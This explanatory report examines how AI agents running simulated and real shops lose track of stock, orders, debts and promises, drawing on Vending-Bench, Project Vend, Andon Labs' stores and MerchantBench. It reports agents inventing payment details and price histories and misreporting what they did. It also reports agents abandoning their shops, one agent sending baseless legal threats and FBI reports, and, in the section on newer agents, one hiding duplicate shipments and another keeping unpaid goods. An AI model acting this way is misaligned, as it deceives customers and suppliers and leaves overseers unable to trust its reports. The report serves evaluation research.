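# Invented payment details, phantom suppliers and broken bookkeeping in shops run by AI agents

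## How an AI agent runs a shop and what it must keep track of

In the spring of 2025, an AI agent running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a time told customers to send their money to a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo. Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of language models, included this in its list of the agent's mistakes, along with missing a sale of Scottish soft drinks and regularly selling metal cubes below cost.

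Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, helped to run that shop. Since 2025 it has also built a simulated vending machine, real vending machines in company offices, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In all of them, the agent decides what to buy, what to charge and whom to pay, while people (or, in the simulation, a second program) do the physical work. Much of the agent's work is bookkeeping. Each entry is easy to make, but the right answer to a customer may depend on an email from five weeks earlier.

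### The loop, the context window and the notes

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program shows the model its instructions and the recent history, and the model writes a request to use a software tool, such as one that sends an email or changes a price. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. If a customer asks for a case of root beer, the agent may search the web in one step, email a wholesaler in the next, and read the reply in another step two days later. Developers call everything around the model (prompts, tools, notes, databases) the scaffolding. The saved log of messages, reasoning and tool calls is called the trace, and researchers read it to find out what went wrong.

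At each step, the model has only the information about the shop that the program includes in its input. The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at one step, and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending business, gave its agents the latest 30,000 tokens of history, or somewhat over 20,000 English words. That space was full after an average of 51 simulated days with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nine with Gemini 1.5 Flash. From then on, every new message pushed out an old one, and a price a supplier had quoted in the first week was no longer in the text the model read.

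A larger context window would only delay the point at which it fills up. It would also cost more, because the model processes the whole window again at each step. Most runs used around 25 million tokens, although none went past 2,000 messages. In Backlund and Petersson's only test of larger windows, which used the small model GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse.

The agents need notes because the full history of a shop would overwhelm the context window. Vending-Bench gives them a scratchpad for free text, a store of labelled entries, and a database they can search by similarity of meaning. Anthropic also gave its shopkeeper note-keeping tools. A note survives after the original message has dropped out of the window, but it returns to the model only when the agent calls the tool that reads it. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never retrieved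 them. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that the agent running the gift shop in San Francisco wrote an attendance policy for its staff, then lost track of it while one worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent applied the policy only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) links these limits to false statements. The company's agents sometimes gave customers wrong information, for instance about special orders. The company says this can happen when the window no longer holds the correct information or when the agent fails to check with a tool. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between the day the window filled up and the day a simulated business broke down.

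### The shops

Vending-Bench, from February 2025, is the most controlled of the setups. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It uses a search engine to find products and wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. The addresses belong to real firms, but another language model, GPT-4o, writes all the replies, using real information about each supplier. An order must include the products, the quantities, the delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge. The goods come a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are in storage.

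The main agent cannot operate the machine directly, so it sends instructions to a sub-agent that stands in for a human worker. The sub-agent can fill the slots, collect the cash, set prices and count the remaining stock, and the main agent can question it about what it did. Each tool call moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A formula calculates each day's sales from prices, the day of the week, the season and the weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The simulation holds the true figures for cash and stock, so a researcher can check any claim in the trace against them, which is much harder in a real shop.

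Project Vend put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Customers paid through Venmo. Claudius also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help, but the tool sent no real email. Andon Labs received the messages, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler, and Claudius did not know that the helper and the supplier were the same company. Its instructions also wrongly described its Slack conversations as email. Some of what Claudius had been told about its own business was therefore untrue, which matters when judging its false statements.

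By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Six models ran the machines, which had made more than $14,000 in total sales. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and take requests over Slack. Andon Labs staff restock the machines and help with orders for a fee, and a person must approve each purchase before any money is spent.

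Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. Observer reported that its agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with $100,000 and a corporate card, and that the premises cost $7,500 a month. Luna handles hiring, ordering, pricing and vendors. Attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs, not Luna, is their legal employer.

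Andon Café in Stockholm opened in the same month with a budget of a little over $21,000, according to the Associated Press. Baristas make and serve the coffee. The agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged the permits and the electricity contract and hired the staff, and it orders the bread. The café was still open in November 2026, when Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days.

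Most of the evidence about these businesses comes from Andon Labs and its partners. The company wrote the benchmark, built the scaffolding, employs the shop staff and chooses which traces to publish, and its *Safety Report* warns that the excerpts may leave out parts of a conversation. Anthropic supplied the model and the customers for Project Vend. Reporters have visited the shop and the café, so they can check what a customer sees, but not what was in the agent's context window at the time.

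The company also has conflicting interests. It exists to find failures, yet its co-founder Axel Backlund told Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are. In September 2026 it opened a waitlist for outsiders who want to run their own organisations on its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Outside readers largely have to trust its selection of cases.

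### What the books must hold

A human shopkeeper with a ledger and a stockroom keeps track of roughly five kinds of facts that change. An AI agent has to get each of these facts from a tool, a message or its own notes.

- Cash. A Vending-Bench tool returns the account balance, but takings stay in the machine until the sub-agent collects them, so the balance alone understates what the business owns. Anthropic's list of Claudius's tools has no bank tool on it, and gives current balances and projected cash flow as examples of what belonged in the notes.
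- Stock on the shelf and in storage. These are two separate counts. In Vending-Bench the main agent can look up the storage itself and asks the sub-agent about the machine, and a notice each morning tells it what has sold. Luna works partly from photos of the shop floor and asks staff to check the rest. One clerk said that he sometimes ignores a request to look in the back, because he does not want to leave the floor unattended.
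- Goods ordered but not yet received. None of the tools that Backlund and Petersson describe lists open orders. The agent has its own order email, a confirmation with an expected arrival date, and eventually a message that the goods are in. Until that last message comes, the order exists only in the inbox and in whatever the agent wrote down.
- Money owed, either way. In the simulation this is mostly the daily fee. Real shops owe rent, wages and refunds. At the office machines Andon Labs pays refunds by hand, so an agent can learn that one has gone out only if somebody tells it. One of those agents also sold customers credit towards later purchases. That brought in cash, but it was a debt all the same.
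- Promises to customers: special orders, delivery dates, discounts. At first these exist only as chat messages. Claudius took pre-orders under the name "Custom Concierge" without any software for tracking customers, which Anthropic afterwards thought would have helped and which a second phase added.

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its name, the agent Luna claims access to a bank account, procurement, inventory, sales data, email, Slack and a phone system. If the list is right, Luna can look up more than Claudius could. But an agent's description of its own tools is weaker evidence than a specification from the people who built them.

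Some of the five kinds are easier to get right than others. If a tool returns the current figure, as one does for the cash balance in the simulation, the agent can correct a mistake with one call. Open orders, debts and promises are harder because the agent has to piece them together from messages that arrived on different days, and some of those messages may no longer be in its context window.

A shop also depends on a few facts that rarely change, such as suppliers' addresses and its own payment details. Because they rarely change, they are stated once, early on, and are easy to overlook after that message drops out of view. The one person who played Vending-Bench for comparison wrote suppliers' email addresses and account numbers in the scratchpad.

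### State, record and two kinds of error

A shop's state is its cash, stock, incoming orders, debts and promises at a given moment. For example, a shop might have $212 in the bank, eight cans of cola in the fridge and forty more on a truck.

A record is an entry that a reliable process creates and stores, and that someone can use to check a statement about the shop's state. For example, the bank's entry for a $40 payment to the cola supplier is a record. An agent's note that it has paid the supplier may be right, but it is only as reliable as the step that produced it, and an agent that later reads a wrong note will repeat the error.

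A state-tracking failure is a mismatch between the actual state and what the agent takes it to be. If the agent sends someone to shelve the forty cans while they are still on the truck, it has made this kind of error, even if it never tells a customer that cola is in stock.

Confabulation is a specific false statement that the agent presents as something it remembered or looked up, when there is no record behind it and no evidence that the agent meant to deceive. For example, when customers needed somewhere to send money, Claudius gave them a Venmo account that did not exist. Anthropic described this as "hallucinated", a broader term that covers any false or unsupported output.

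The two errors can occur together or separately. An agent can miscount its cola and say nothing about it, and an agent with an accurate cash balance can still send a customer to an account that does not exist. Because the definition includes the words "without evidence", the label depends on what the trace contains. If the agent's reasoning showed that it had no account details and chose to make some up, the same message would look much more like a lie.

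## Treating an expected delivery as one that has arrived

The most common failure in Vending-Bench occurs when an agent assumes that stock has arrived because it is due that day. The wholesaler's email confirming the order gives the expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent tells its sub-agent to move the goods from storage to the machine. If the goods don't arrive until later in the day, the sub-agent finds nothing to load and reports an error.

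At this point the agent has lost nothing. It could wait for the email that announces the goods, or check storage again in the afternoon. Backlund and Petersson found that agents tended instead to look for the cause of the error, settle on a wrong one, such as a dishonest supplier or a broken system, and act on it. Some never went back to running the machine.

### The error as a ledger

In this example, an agent with $500 orders 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each, $117 in all, to arrive on Thursday. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once placed an order of this size and price, but the days here are made up. The example leaves out the $2 daily fee and assumes that the wholesaler charges the account immediately. The table compares the correct entries with the agent's.

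| Moment | Cash | Correct: in transit | Correct: in storage | Agent: in transit | Agent: in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the order | $500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday, after the order | $383 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Thursday morning | $383 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Thursday evening | $383 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The two ledgers begin to differ on Thursday morning, when the agent moves 60 cans from "in transit" to "in storage" although the cans have not arrived. The date in the confirmation was a forecast. The agent should have waited for the second email, which reports the actual delivery, before changing the entry.

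Adding up the books would not expose the mistake, because cash plus goods at cost comes to $500 in both ledgers all week. The agent has to check the actual stock, and one call to the storage tool on Thursday morning would have returned zero cans.

By evening the agent's ledger is right again without anyone correcting it. The lasting harm comes from what the agent enters in the meantime to explain the sub-agent's error. The goods may be missing because the truck is a few hours late, or because the supplier took the money and sent nothing. An agent that settles on the second explanation will remove the 60 cans from its ledger and enter a $117 claim against the supplier. Once the truck arrives, the ledger is short by 60 cans and includes a debt that nobody owes, and waiting will not fix it. The agent could correct it after the email announcing the goods, but only if it reads the email and gives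 up its explanation.

This chain starts with a state-tracking failure. The agent has a genuine confirmation email but wrongly takes it to mean the goods have arrived. It invents facts only later, when it has to explain the failed restock to somebody.

The simulation is partly to blame. The confirmation gives a date, the agent starts each day in the morning, and the truck may come in the afternoon, so an agent that acts promptly will sometimes be early. But real deliveries work this way too, and a shopkeeper who finds the stockroom empty in the morning will usually check again later in the day. The person who played Vending-Bench for comparison knew nothing about the simulation beforehand and was still selling at the end. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped after eight days on average, while its context window took 32 days to fill, so forgetting is not a good explanation either.

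### Good averages and very bad runs

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, all from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, and gave each five runs of up to 2,000 messages. (Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are identical to the cent, so its figures look like those of a single run.) They scored each run by net worth, which counted the cash in the account, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold goods at the price the agent had paid. The human player had one five-hour run.

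| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 0 |

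Sonnet's average result was more than two and a half times the human's, but in its worst run it sold nothing. It increased its net worth in three of five runs, and o3-mini did so in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days. An owner who hired one of these agents would have got a single run, which could easily have been a bad one.

The human player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however often they repeated the task. That is plausible, but it is one person's guess after one attempt, and nobody has measured how much human results vary.

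In its best run, the same Sonnet model carefully tracked how many units of each product remained and how fast they sold, and it noticed that weekends were busier. When it ordered the 60 cans of Red Bull, it told the supplier that it had 46 left and sold six or seven on an average day. Of all the models, Sonnet most often asked its sub-agent what had happened during a restock. The others generally handed over the task and did not follow up.

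Even the best run had a gap in its stock-keeping. The agent watched the machine's stock but neglected its storage, so when the machine ran low, it ordered more goods from suppliers instead of using what it already had. The stock in storage kept growing, and much of the record net worth consisted of unsold products. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it was a different run.

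Backlund and Petersson say that the models' failures "usually" follow this pattern of errors over delivery dates, and they describe examples from three of their four strongest models. They do not count the runs that failed this way, so nobody outside the company can say whether the pattern accounts for half of the failed runs or nearly all of them.

Removing the daily fee, to test whether the pressure of paying it caused the poor sales, did not increase sales in runs with GPT-4o mini. The agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

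### What the agents did after the failed restock

The best-known case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed its orders had arrived before they had, and could not stock the machine. It also misunderstood a rule, thinking that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the actual limit was ten days of unpaid fees. This made it believe it faced an urgent deadline, although it had plenty of money to pay the fee.

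The agent searched the web for emergency contacts and looked for a support team, which the simulation does not have. It wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. About fifty messages later, it announced that the business was closing. The simulation has no way to close a business, so the $2 fee continued. Since the agent had recorded the business as terminated, it treated the fee as theft and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI.

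Each of these steps follows from the one before. A further charge would have been worth complaining about if the business had closed, but the only evidence for the closure was the agent's own notice. In later emails the agent cited the termination and its date as fact, then falsely claimed that it had surrendered all assets to the FBI. When the program prompted it to carry on, it replied that there was no business left to operate. The run continued for roughly 700 more messages, the last of which was empty.

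In one of these replies, the agent reported $24 stolen and $476 remaining. The $476 equals the starting $500 less twelve daily fees and matches Sonnet's lowest score, so this is probably the run behind the minimum in the table.

This episode happened in the simulation, although some press accounts set it in Anthropic's office. The customers and the $2 were simulated, and the email never reached the FBI. The episode also predates the office shop. Backlund and Petersson's paper is from February 2025, and Anthropic described its shop as the next step after that benchmark. Andon Labs also says its physical machines came after the benchmark's release. The model in the FBI episode was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

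In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent blamed low sales on the machine's location, but the actual problem was that it had not worked out how to stock the machine. It looked up permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors about other places to trade. These steps would have been sensible if the location were bad, but the agent had not checked whether the machine had anything in it to sell.

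The worst o3-mini run also began with goods that were still in transit. The agent tried to find someone who could resolve the problem, and later it stopped making tool calls in the required format. It wrote that it would now advance to the next day, but the day did not change because writing this did not trigger the tool. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. The agent's statements about what it was doing were false every time, since no tool result followed any of them in the trace.

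Gemini 1.5 Pro also treated an expected delivery as one that had arrived. It then wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting balance. The second error is harder to excuse than the first because the agent could have checked its balance with one tool call. The false claim fit the story of a failing business that the agent had put together.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shows what happens when the second wrong entry stays in the books. The agent looked in storage once, before its order came, and concluded that a supplier called Adrian Everett had charged it and sent nothing. The supplier had sent the goods, and they arrived. The agent wrote to him every day. It began with 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually gave him one second. The final demand had three parts:

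- a refund of $272.50 for the products
- $154 for 77 days of location fees
- at least $30,500 for the destruction of the business

The agent correctly calculated the total of $30,926.50, including the middle item of $154 for 77 days at $2 a day. But the demand was based on a delivery failure that had not occurred, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed this. To find the mistake, someone would have had to look in the storeroom, where the agent had goods worth more than half of its starting capital and could have sold them at any time.

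Gemini 2.0 Flash made a similar mistake but recovered. By message 245, the agent had declared that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later it was asking for anything to do, and around message 1,000 it began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. In the story, the character checked its inbox. The agent had seen the delivery email before, but this time it noticed from the date that the email had come after its attempt to restock. The goods had arrived too late for that attempt and were now in storage. The agent sent the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

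The agent recovered by comparing the date of the email with the date of the failed attempt. Bookkeepers call this kind of check reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same thing to find errors. Both dates had been available for hundreds of messages, but nothing in the agent's instructions or tools made it compare them, and it seems to have done so by luck.

### Whether newer agents still make the mistake

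These models have been superseded, so it is now more useful to know whether their successors still treat an expected delivery date as proof that the goods have arrived. The published evidence is only enough for a partial answer.

Andon Labs released a second version of the benchmark in November 2025. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer adds to it. Suppliers can now deliver late, try to cheat the agent or go out of business, so the date in a confirmation email is less reliable than before. But the mistake of counting an order as delivered too early is easier to avoid in other ways, because the agent's instructions state that orders appear in the storage inventory when they arrive, and the agent has better tools for notes and reminders.

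As of 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,514.70, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76. A day later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models: GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. Newer models have since appeared, including the two tested on office tasks in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). These amounts can't be compared with the $2,217.93 of 2025 because the run length and scoring method have changed.

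Agents with these scores could still be making many errors. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra made roughly a quarter of that. However, the estimate doesn't come from a person playing the game, and most of the gap could be due to weak negotiation or poor choice of products rather than bookkeeping errors.

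The spread of the scores is better evidence about early collapse. On the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 plus or minus $1,074 over five runs. If one of those runs had ended at $476, as Sonnet's worst did in 2025, the plus-or-minus figure would have been at least $3,700, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The same calculation rules out such a collapse for all of the top ten models. So none of them seems to have given up in the first weeks over a missing delivery.

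Even so, they may sometimes send a sub-agent to fetch goods that are still on a truck. An agent that did so and checked again the next morning would lose almost nothing, so the mistake would not show in its score. It could show only in the traces, and Andon Labs publishes only selected excerpts of those.

The excerpts from September 2026 are mainly about deception. According to the company's own summary, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. The last two cases suggest that some of the new agents track deliveries fairly closely. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. To do that, an agent has to compare what arrived with what it ordered, which Haiku failed to do in 2025.

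Models still get other facts wrong, however. Andon Labs says that they "misremember prices all the time", so it does not count every false price as a lie. Because the collection was chosen to illustrate lying, it may well leave out honest mistakes about delivery dates, and it does not show that models have stopped making them.

In *MerchantBench*, a separate test from Alibaba and several Chinese universities, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, with a chance to act every twelve hours. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, in two kinds of scaffolding, for 48 runs in all. The products and the demand for them came from records of a real wholesale marketplace.

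The shop in MerchantBench holds no stock. It buys each item from a supplier after a customer has ordered it, and the supplier ships it. An agent therefore cannot count stock that is still on its way as stock that has arrived, but it must track the progress of each order. The shop pays the supplier when the customer orders, and the customer's money becomes available only after a delay of up to a week from delivery. Counting that money as cash on the day of delivery would be a similar mistake. But the agent has less to remember than in the first Vending-Bench, because it has tools that list open orders, show the history of any order and summarise the money still to come.

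The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the scaffolding with more built-in tools, finished with 27.3% of what the three human players made on average, though none of them had experience selling online. A simple program with fixed rules did better than six of the 16 combinations of model and scaffolding. These figures reflect more than tracking errors. Based on the traces, Shi and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen partly because some agents did less and less as the year went on and others kept to a strategy that was not working.

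In one trace, an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max recorded on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285, although 83 days were left. It stopped filling empty places in its shop because new products would have had no time to sell. It discovered the error when the simulation continued past day 285. The agent received the current time at every step, so it was wrong only about the final day.

That mistake probably lost the shop only a few days of sales, because it was bound to become obvious as time passed. A false belief about how the shop works can last far longer. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that taking down weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. In this simulation, each product attracts its own demand, so removing one does nothing for the others. The agent kept acting on its theory, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day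 322. Shi and colleagues present this as a local error that became a lasting policy through the agent's memory. Haiku's belief about Adrian Everett lasted in a similar way, although the simulation sends an email when goods arrive and checking storage again would have corrected it.

MerchantBench also includes an agent that gave up too soon. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, although it still had useful actions available. It then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 opportunities, or about two thirds of them. Its messages were less dramatic than Sonnet's letters to the FBI, but the practical result was similar, since a working shop was left unattended.

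Two other benchmarks from 2026 are closer to the original problem because their agents hold stock. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a simulated year on a Chinese online marketplace. The agent has to buy inventory, ship orders, handle returns and withdraw its revenue in time to pay the next operating charge. *RetailBench* (2026) simulates a supermarket and lists three recurring failures in current agents. One is "incomplete evidence acquisition", in which the agent acts before gathering the information it needs. The agents of 2025 did the same when they ordered a restock without first checking storage.

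## Losing count of orders, stock and money owed

In a real shop, people usually discover an agent's bookkeeping error when unneeded goods arrive or no one comes to open up.

### Napkins, tomatoes and candles

By May 2026, Mona, the agent that runs Andon Café in Stockholm, had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes used, the Associated Press reported. It bought far too much bread on some days, and on others it missed the bakeries' daily deadline, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu. The café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the surplus napkins were probably a small part of the loss.

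Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the likely cause is Mona's limited context window, because Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of it. That may explain some of these purchases, but it does not explain all of them.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of why Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the café's sandwiches. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast. Mona had noticed a real stock problem but chosen a bad solution, and a complete list of past orders would not have helped. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona made this mistake because it either did not know or did not consider what equipment the kitchen had, not because it had forgotten an order.

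The 6,000 napkins are harder to classify because the Associated Press gives only the total. If Mona bought them all at once, it misjudged how many a small café needs or misread the size of a wholesale case. If it bought 500 at a time and forgot each order, Petersson's explanation fits well. Losing track of orders could also explain the trouble with bread. An agent that has forgotten this morning's order may place it again, and one that wrongly believes it has ordered will miss the deadline. But Mona may simply have acted too late.

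Mona often tried to undo its mistakes by sending suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person should approve such messages. The emails also make the bookkeeping harder, because the agent has to remember both the original order and the requested change, and find out whether the supplier accepted the change.

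At Andon Market in San Francisco, the agent Luna kept ordering candles. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times article from April, describes candles of every shape, size and smell, along with two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and four copies of a book about mushrooms. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and listed them for sale.

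The article presents the seat covers as a failure of memory. If that is right, Luna knew it had the covers but had forgotten why it bought them. But 1,000 covers would last a small staff for a very long time, so Luna may instead have remembered why it bought them and decided to sell the surplus, though that would be an odd choice for a boutique.

The shop's employees cannot easily catch some of these errors. Andon Market has no price tags because the founders wanted customers to ask Luna what things cost. According to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), the employees apparently do not know the prices either. If Luna quotes $28 for a mug on Monday and $18 on Tuesday, a clerk has no list to check either price against.

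### How to tell forgetting from poor judgment

Luna may have bought too many candles because it lost track of the ones it had or because it overestimated how many the shop needed, and each cause would leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Luna forgot | Luna judged badly |
|---|---|---|
| Trace just before an order | No earlier candle orders in the context window, and no check of the stock | Earlier orders or current stock in view |
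| Time between orders | Repeats come after the last order has dropped out of view | Repeats come at any interval |
| Products ordered | Often the same candle again | Often new kinds of candle |
| Rerun with the order history added | Luna stops buying candles | Luna buys more candles |

The news reports describe the candles on the shelves but not what was in Luna's context window when it ordered them. The variety of candles is weak evidence of poor judgment rather than forgetting, since an agent that repeats a forgotten order would tend to buy the same product. But an agent that had forgotten all its candles might also search again each time and find different ones.

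A researcher could get a clearer answer by taking the trace up to a candle order, adding a list of earlier orders and current stock, and running the model from that point several times. If it still bought candles, forgetting was not the problem. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs ran a similar test on Luna's decision to dismiss a worker, replaying the scenario with seven models. That test shows how different models act on the same information, but explaining the candle orders would require giving the same model different information.

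Andon Labs changed the model that runs the café, which allows a rough comparison between the two models. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June, by which time GPT-5.5 had replaced Google's Gemini. A barista said Mona now double-checked how much of everything the café had, down to the box. This suggests that Mona could always have checked its stock by asking the staff, but often did not ask under Gemini. However, this is one employee's impression, and Andon Labs may have changed the tools or instructions at the same time.

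The café still ran short of food despite better stock checks. On the day of the June visit, Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. By November the display held almost no food, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese retelling of a later visit. Mona had stopped buying pastries and fresh food after noticing in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Groups of office workers came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left.

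If this account is accurate, Mona had not lost any records. It had correct information about waste but drew a bad conclusion from it, since a café with no food has no waste but also loses its lunch customers. Someone who saw only the empty display might have assumed Mona had forgotten to order, as it may have done with the buns in June.

### Bookings, shifts and a forgotten policy

An agent that takes a booking has to record it and tell the staff, because they usually have to do the work on the day. Nextgov reports that Mona booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff.

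The Ukrainian article *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (InternetUA, 2026) reports the opposite, that Mona warned a barista about an event for 150 people that nobody had planned. Nextgov's account is more credible, because its reporter visited the café and spoke to a barista, whereas in November InternetUA was still repeating the Associated Press's sales figures from May. The original booking request would show which account is correct.

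Mona also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver had no key or door code and no way to leave the boxes. A correct calendar entry would not have prevented this, because Mona would still have had to work out that nobody would be there to open the door.

Luna similarly forgot to schedule anyone to work on its opening weekend, SFist reported, and got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. Later in April, mistakes in the schedule closed the shop for three days, according to the New York Times article. Luna set the opening hours and drew up the staff schedule itself, so it probably had the information it needed to find the empty shifts by comparing the two.

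The forgotten attendance policy is better documented, although the accounts disagree on some points. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, says that Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before the hire. Under the handbook, three unannounced late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal. The worker Luna eventually dismissed once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of this worker's 17 late arrivals.

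So Luna lacked both the rule and most of the facts needed to apply it. The missing rule probably mattered more, because six recorded late arrivals would have been enough for a formal warning if three of them were unannounced and fell within the same 30 days.

Andon Labs wrote in a post of 14 August that the handbook "disappeared from Luna's memory", as quoted in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). But the handbook may still have been in storage. If Luna found it in the memory search that Andon Labs asked for, Luna had stopped consulting the text but had not lost it. After the search, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

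Forgetting could explain the delay, but so could Luna's leniency as a boss. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), drawing on other German coverage, reports 27 late arrivals without a warning and generosity with days off. Stan, however, says Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training for months. The 27 late arrivals may include other employees, and the warnings may have been informal, but neither article says so.

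Luna could apply a rule firmly to a single incident as it happened. When the worker said they were going out to a store again, Luna told them to "STOP", because nobody else was there to watch the shop. But it failed to add up the worker's late arrivals over several months, which fits the explanation that it had lost track of the policy.

Other details fit leniency better than forgetting. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* quotes Andon Labs as saying Luna "needed a nudge" to reach a decision. World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了*, citing the San Francisco Standard, says the company's engineers had to go over the violations repeatedly before the violations counted as grounds for dismissal. If Luna already had the handbook in view by then, forgetting explains only part of the delay. The published accounts name different models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unclear which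 one forgot the policy.

In July, an employee told Luna that they would be half an hour late, then stopped replying and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, then running on Claude Fable 5, logged this as "no issue", according to News Anyway. Any later count of late openings based on that log would miss this one. Luna may have had all the facts when it wrote the entry, but an agent reading it a month later would not, so Luna's poor judgment in being lenient would look like a lost record.

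The dismissed worker also threw good merchandise in the trash, World Journal reports. A stock list that only adds deliveries and subtracts sales would still include the discarded items until someone counted the shelves and corrected it.

### Credits that paid for themselves

An agent can make a promise without noticing that it has taken on a debt. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* of August 2025 describes the clearest case. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" at an office vending business and sold everything for $1, including expensive special orders.

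A customer who didn't want anything in stock asked whether he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, whom the report calls Ben, then offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits. The agent at first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a fair exchange. Ben asked it to recalculate, and it agreed that 1,000 credits of $50 each came to $50,000. The multiplication was correct, but the shop would owe Ben 50 times what he was paying.

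Shortly afterwards, the agent let Ben pay for the credits out of the credits themselves. It deducted $1,000 from his $50,000 for the purchase and $13 for his other Happy Hour orders, leaving him with $48,987. In a later alert to Andon Labs, however, the agent described the same purchase as money coming in.

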